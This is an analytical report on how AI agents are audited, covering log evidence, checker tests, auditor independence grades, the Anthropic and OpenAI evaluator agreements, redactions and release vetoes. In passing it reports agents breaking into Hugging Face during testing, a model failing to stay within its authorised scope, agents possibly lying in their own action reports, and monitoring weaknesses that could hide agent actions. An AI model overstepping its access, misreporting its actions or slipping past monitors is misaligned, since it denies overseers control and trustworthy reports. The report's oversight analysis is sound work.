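The agent's success depended heavily on how the booking page displayed the change. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the page showed nothing extra, in 2 when it showed a reminder and a link, and in 15 when it showed the new location. An auditor who saw only the wrong bookings might conclude that the agent was careless and miss that showing the new location on the page would prevent most of the errors.

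To judge such a run, the auditor has to know when the page first showed the old location, when it changed, and what reached the model. A server log can show that the server sent a page, but not that the model received it. Even proof that the model received the page doesn't show that it took the information into account.

Kadu and colleagues tested their own checkers by altering saved records and seeing whether the checkers gave the right verdict. The first test had 28 cases, 18 altered and 10 valid. The checker that reconstructs whether the agent succeeded gave the expected verdict in all 28. The one that decides whether a run should count did so in 24, and the one that repeats the evaluator's original checks on the saved records did so in only 10. A record can therefore pass one checker and still have a fault that another would find.

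The results also depended on who designed the test. In one round, an AI model that had seen the rules but not the code designed the cases, and Kadu and colleagues built them. The full system accepted none of the 26 altered records as clean. In another round, a different AI model both designed and built the cases. The system accepted 12 of 39 altered records as clean, gave no verdict on two, and rejected 3 of 16 valid ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in that round, so the error rates are not settled. But the contrast is a good reason not to rely on tests built by a checker's own makers.

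Kadu and colleagues wrote a 143-line program to check the clinic records. It caught 11 of the 12 kinds of alteration it was meant to detect, as many as the full system did. An auditor with little time could start with a program like this, as long as she states what it doesn't cover.

### What an `evaluation_context` field can support

For the broken mug, suppose the refund agent's `evaluation_context` is: "I looked up order 4417. The mug cost $18 and arrived damaged, so it qualifies for a full refund." The shop can check parts of this against its order system's and payment provider's logs, which the agent can't alter.

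| Claim | The field alone | The field with independent logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the order before paying | Something to check | The times of the lookup and the payment can confirm or refute it |
| The mug cost $18 | Something to check | The order record at that time can settle it |
| The mug arrived damaged | Repeats what the customer said | The logs can't settle it without a photo or a returned item |
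| The agent paid because of the rule on damaged goods | A possible reason | The logs can show that the payment fits the rule, but not that the rule decided it |

An engineer can use the field on its own to help find a fault, or as a warning that there may be one. If the agent writes that it skipped the lookup, the shop should investigate, even though the admission may be wrong. The field alone shouldn't make a failed run pass, and a reassuring explanation doesn't justify skipping the other checks.

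A build gate can check the agent's account of its actions against independent logs. If the agent reports a lookup that isn't in the order system's log, code can fail the run without an LLM judge. The agent may have lied or the log may be incomplete, and either problem needs attention before a release.

Logs can't establish why the agent acted as it did, but experiments can help. The shop could repeat the task with a customer who claims that the mug cost $180 when the order record shows $18. If the agent refunds $18 in all 20 runs, it probably relies on the record, at least in this situation. By the rule of three, it could still do something else in up to about 15% of such runs.

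An auditor could take 100 of the agent's accounts of its actions, chosen at random, and count how many contain a claim that the logs contradict. If she finds 20, she has good reason to distrust the agent's other statements. If she finds none, she can have more confidence in them, but she can test the accounts only where logs exist, and the agent may be less accurate about things that weren't logged.

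## Who appoints, pays and edits the auditor, and who can stop a release

Reliable logs are of little use if the auditor depends on the company she is checking, or if the company can cut her findings. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria, which are whom the auditor answers to, what her AI tools share with the agent, and who could have tampered with the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade of the whole audit.

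| Grade | Whom the auditor answers to | What her AI tools share with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody else, because the agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version and set-up | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same managers as the agent's team | Some software, but the model is a different version | The company or its supplier, which controls the logs |
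| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service; the model and tools come from another supplier | A supplier that invents records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays her and can enforce access | No trained component; she uses models from several other suppliers, or plain code for the decisive checks | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware that makes the records |

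Suppose a regulator appoints and pays a firm to audit the bank's agent, and the firm has a legal right to the records. This arrangement earns a 3. The firm reads the traces with an LLM judge that runs on an older version of the agent's own model, which earns a 1. The logs are signed and an outsider holds their fingerprints, so the evidence earns a 2. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, 1. It would be 0 if the judge used the same model and set-up as the agent. Giving the regulator more power wouldn't raise the grade, but using a judge and tools from another supplier would raise it to 2.

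### Why the lowest grade counts

A judge that resembles the agent tends to miss the same faults. Suppose each of them misses a share p of some kind of fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

`both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)`

If each misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% escape and the judge adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine LLM judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which about 5% of faults would escape both. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. The judges in the study were scoring text, not auditing agents, so the correlation in an audit could be quite different.

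The argument for taking the minimum is that a company needs only one weak point to get a clean report it doesn't deserve. It can pressure a dependent auditor, benefit from a judge that shares the agent's blind spots, or alter the logs. Averaging scores of 3, 1 and 2 gives 2, which would credit the audit for strengths that don't protect it against the weak judge.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the minimum has a problem too. It assumes that a 2 for evidence is worth as much as a 2 for the auditor's tools, which nobody has shown. Splitting the lowest level of the tools scale in two would raise the scores of the firm's judge and the whole audit from 1 to 2, even though the audit itself hadn't changed.

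Their calculations show how this can mislead. They assumed values for how often each kind of auditor catches and reports faults that the agent missed, then looked at the kind of fault each audit handles worst. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would catch and report 9% of these faults. An internal team with different tools and the best records would catch and report 52%, compared with 46% for an audit with a 2 on every scale, even though the internal team's grade is only 1. These percentages depend on assumptions, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, and are not measurements. But they are a good reason to publish all three grades, as the protocol requires, and not just the lowest.

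An auditor with employee-like access can still get a low grade. When METR reads Anthropic's logs, it gets a 1 for evidence if Anthropic controls the logs and nobody outside the company holds signed copies. METR could also get a 0 or 1 for its tools if it used Claude to read the records of Claude agents. Its independence is hard to grade because Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it, and the scale has a single grade for appointment and payment.

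The grades also don't cover who edits the auditor's report or whether anyone has to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI covered editing in their autumn 2026 agreements.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares the announced terms of Anthropic's October agreement with METR and OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The Anthropic terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and Reuters. The OpenAI terms come mostly from Mowshowitz, who quotes the announcements at length.

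| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo: selected models, training data and monitoring systems. METR: one large training run. Transluce: alignment tests and their results. Goodfire: the internals of models |
| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
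| Internal messages | Not singled out, though access to internal tools may include them | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool, according to critics |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's September pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Pay | METR takes none | METR takes none; OpenAI has offered other outside testers money or subsidised computing |
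| Redaction | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for cuts of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | METR can publish on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |
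| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic gives one auditor a broad view, while OpenAI gives four assessors narrower tasks. An advantage of narrow tasks is that they can produce testable claims. Apollo will assess four such claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers will be able to see which claims Apollo supports and which it couldn't assess.

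But four assessors with narrow tasks can miss problems that fall outside all of them. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said embedded evaluators should verify that a company follows its safety commitments, and report incidents. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its commitments. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour but got a study of one training run, although it can choose its own priorities within that run.

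Anthropic still withholds the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, Clubic reports, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. The concern applies to METR, which now also works with OpenAI. To limit leaks, METR keeps the six people separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

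### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised the same kind of access an employee has, and critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read Slack. Slack access is important because people often discuss a problem in messages before they write a formal document about it, if they write one at all.

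OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most.

The disagreement is partly because OpenAI made two promises. Its announcement, quoted by ITPro, tied the agreements to the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessment. OpenAI probably kept that promise. It's much harder to argue that it kept Altman's, since an ordinary employee can talk to a colleague about work without involving management. The lack of standards could explain a cautious start, but Anthropic had announced broader access a month earlier under the same conditions.

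Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test because a model kept failing it. Under Apollo's rule on conversations, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours as fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would know only that something was missing, not that it was a failed test.

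### Three dismissals

An auditor also depends on employees willing to talk to her. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. NPR reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators on that inquiry.

According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. In their statements, the researchers focus on the company's attitude to outside scrutiny. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and "nobody had a good answer". Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI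 wanted to abandon quietly. All three believe the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

Both accounts could be true, since someone may break a confidentiality rule at a company that is also becoming less open. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. The researchers' criticism of the November terms doesn't depend on whether the dismissals were justified, because anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's promise.

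Whatever the reason, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. If there were a clear written rule on what employees may share, OpenAI could enforce it against real leaks, and engineers would know that they won't lose their jobs for describing a dropped test. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters. Apollo's terms make privacy difficult for anyone not on the approved list.

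### Who can cut the report

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, but may not reveal what Anthropic cut. Apollo can likewise explain how OpenAI's cuts affect its conclusions. Both arrangements are better than the one for last summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

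Anthropic's right to redact warrants as much caution as OpenAI's. The categories it covers may be narrow, but the most useful evidence can fall within them, as it did in METR's study of research speed. Reuters reports that this overlap between safety evidence and trade secrets is a central difficulty in negotiations between evaluators and AI companies. In both arrangements, the company decides disputed redactions and the auditor can only complain.

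An auditor's complaint about redactions is more useful if it specifies what was cut. METR's report on the Hugging Face inquiry opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR had read the original, so it was able to describe the redactions Anthropic made for the public version in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A reader who learns that the company cut one figure in a supporting argument can still rely on most of a report, but if the cut removed the only evidence for the main conclusion, she has to take that conclusion on trust.

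The company and the auditor could agree in advance on a referee to settle serious disputes. The referee would have to follow the same security rules as the auditor but could work quickly, since she would read only the few disputed paragraphs rather than the whole record. Neither company has announced such a referee.

Evaluators with less access also have less freedom to publish. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. That gives Anthropic more control over SecureBio's findings than OpenAI has announced over Apollo's. Suppose three of ten small reviews are unfavourable and a company blocks two of those three. The public then sees eight reviews, only one of them unfavourable, even though nothing in them is false. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. Until then, it could at least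 list every review it has commissioned, including any it has blocked.

### Who pays

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, which is its standard policy for such assessments. METR says that donations cover most of its costs and that it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Even with these restrictions, METR reported in August that it had received about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

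METR accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company has to provide its model for METR to test it, but free use for other work is a benefit that a displeased company could withdraw. METR discloses the free use, and publishing its approximate value would let readers judge how much it matters.

An auditor can have social as well as financial ties to the company it audits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He believes METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for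 accountants. These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that it is willing to disagree. But a reader of a redacted report has to rely on the auditor's judgment, so even the appearance of a conflict is a problem.

Commercial evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI pays some outside assessors in money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on a favourable result, according to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to report favourably, but an assessor may still hope for another contract and could lose it by writing a harsh report, even if nobody breaks the rule. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which could want other work from AI companies.

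A company may also want to buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks more like contract work than an audit. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which is useful but doesn't show the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

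Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good rule, but METR's six employees use Anthropic's office and computers. A pooled fund would go further. Every large developer would pay into it, and an independent board would choose and pay the auditors. A developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. If the board could also enforce access, these auditors would earn the top grade for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

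The cost would be small. The earlier estimate was that three deep studies at each of four companies would take about seven people a year. At $500,000 per person, that is $3.5 million in total, or less than $1 million per company. Deciding who appoints the board is harder. If the developers do, they will indirectly recreate the old conflict of interest. The companies, in turn, may distrust a board appointed by METR's donors.

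### Who can stop a release

None of the announced arrangements lets an auditor stop a release. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic can still release the model. OpenAI can likewise release a model despite the findings of its long-standing programme of outside tests. It describes the results as a supplement to the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities.

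Public authorities are the outsiders with some power to stop a release. The European Commission can keep a model off the EU market in urgent cases. In the United States, the government's review of frontier models is formally voluntary, but *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a commentary on that review, argues that a single suspension changed how companies release their models. It cites a former White House adviser who called the system involuntary licensing in practice. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell what the government demanded or whether its demands made the models safer.

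Most stops come from inside the company. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over safety, even under strong commercial pressure.

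But one visible stop doesn't show how often a company finds a similar problem and releases the model anyway. OpenAI also chose the tests and the standard for passing them, and it can change its mind. If it later releases a repaired version, the public will want to know whether the repair worked or the company relaxed the standard. An outsider could check by repeating the original tests on the new version, but only with access to both.

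### A veto, a published objection or advice

A binding veto would be the strongest protection against a company that ignores a warning, but it would also block safe releases when the auditor objects by mistake. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned releases are truly dangerous, and an auditor objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The auditor would block 4 dangerous releases and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of the vetoes would be mistakes. With these numbers, the veto would still be worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that helps someone build a weapon would do far more harm than that, but a veto would make no sense if the only risk were a slightly less polite customer-service agent.

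A veto also changes how people treat the auditor. A company that can choose its auditor would look for one who rarely objects, so a veto does little unless someone else appoints the auditor. The company might also share less with an auditor who can stop its launch, and customers might take the auditor's silence as approval of everything she didn't examine. With few qualified auditors, a release could wait for weeks because nobody was free to review it. For these reasons, a veto fits a public authority better than a private auditor. An authority can be held accountable through courts and appeals, and it could limit the veto to a short list of severe dangers.

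Under a duty to publish, the company could release the model, but the auditor's objection and the company's reply would have to appear by the day of release. A bank could then read the objection before it moved its agent to the new model, and a regulator could decide whether to step in. A mistaken objection would embarrass the company and perhaps reduce its sales, but it wouldn't block a good model. The duty would work less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, since buyers may not care enough to wait.

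Anthropic's agreement already gives METR much of the freedom this would need, but the announced terms don't include a deadline tied to the release or require Anthropic to respond. METR's spring report on four companies covered a period that ended on 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, about nine weeks later. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. An objection published that late can improve the next release but can't warn anyone about the current one. The auditor could publish a one-page objection on the day of a model release and the full report afterwards. Redactions would need the same deadline, or the company could delay an objection by arguing about its wording.

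An auditor that can only advise is the easiest kind to arrange, and its advice can work well. After METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. OpenAI wanted to know about these faults and could fix them without giving up a product. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so even here the public has only OpenAI's word that the faults were fixed. Advice is weakest when following it would delay a profitable launch, which is also when an outside opinion matters most.

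A reasonable arrangement would give private auditors the right to publish an objection by the release date and leave the power to stop a release with public authorities. Auditors could still advise privately on minor faults, as long as they can check the repairs.

A veto over releases can't prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it would have had to stop the test to prevent the break-in. Auditors should therefore also be able to object before a dangerous test or before a company gives a new model to its own staff, at least when the agents involved could reach systems outside the company.
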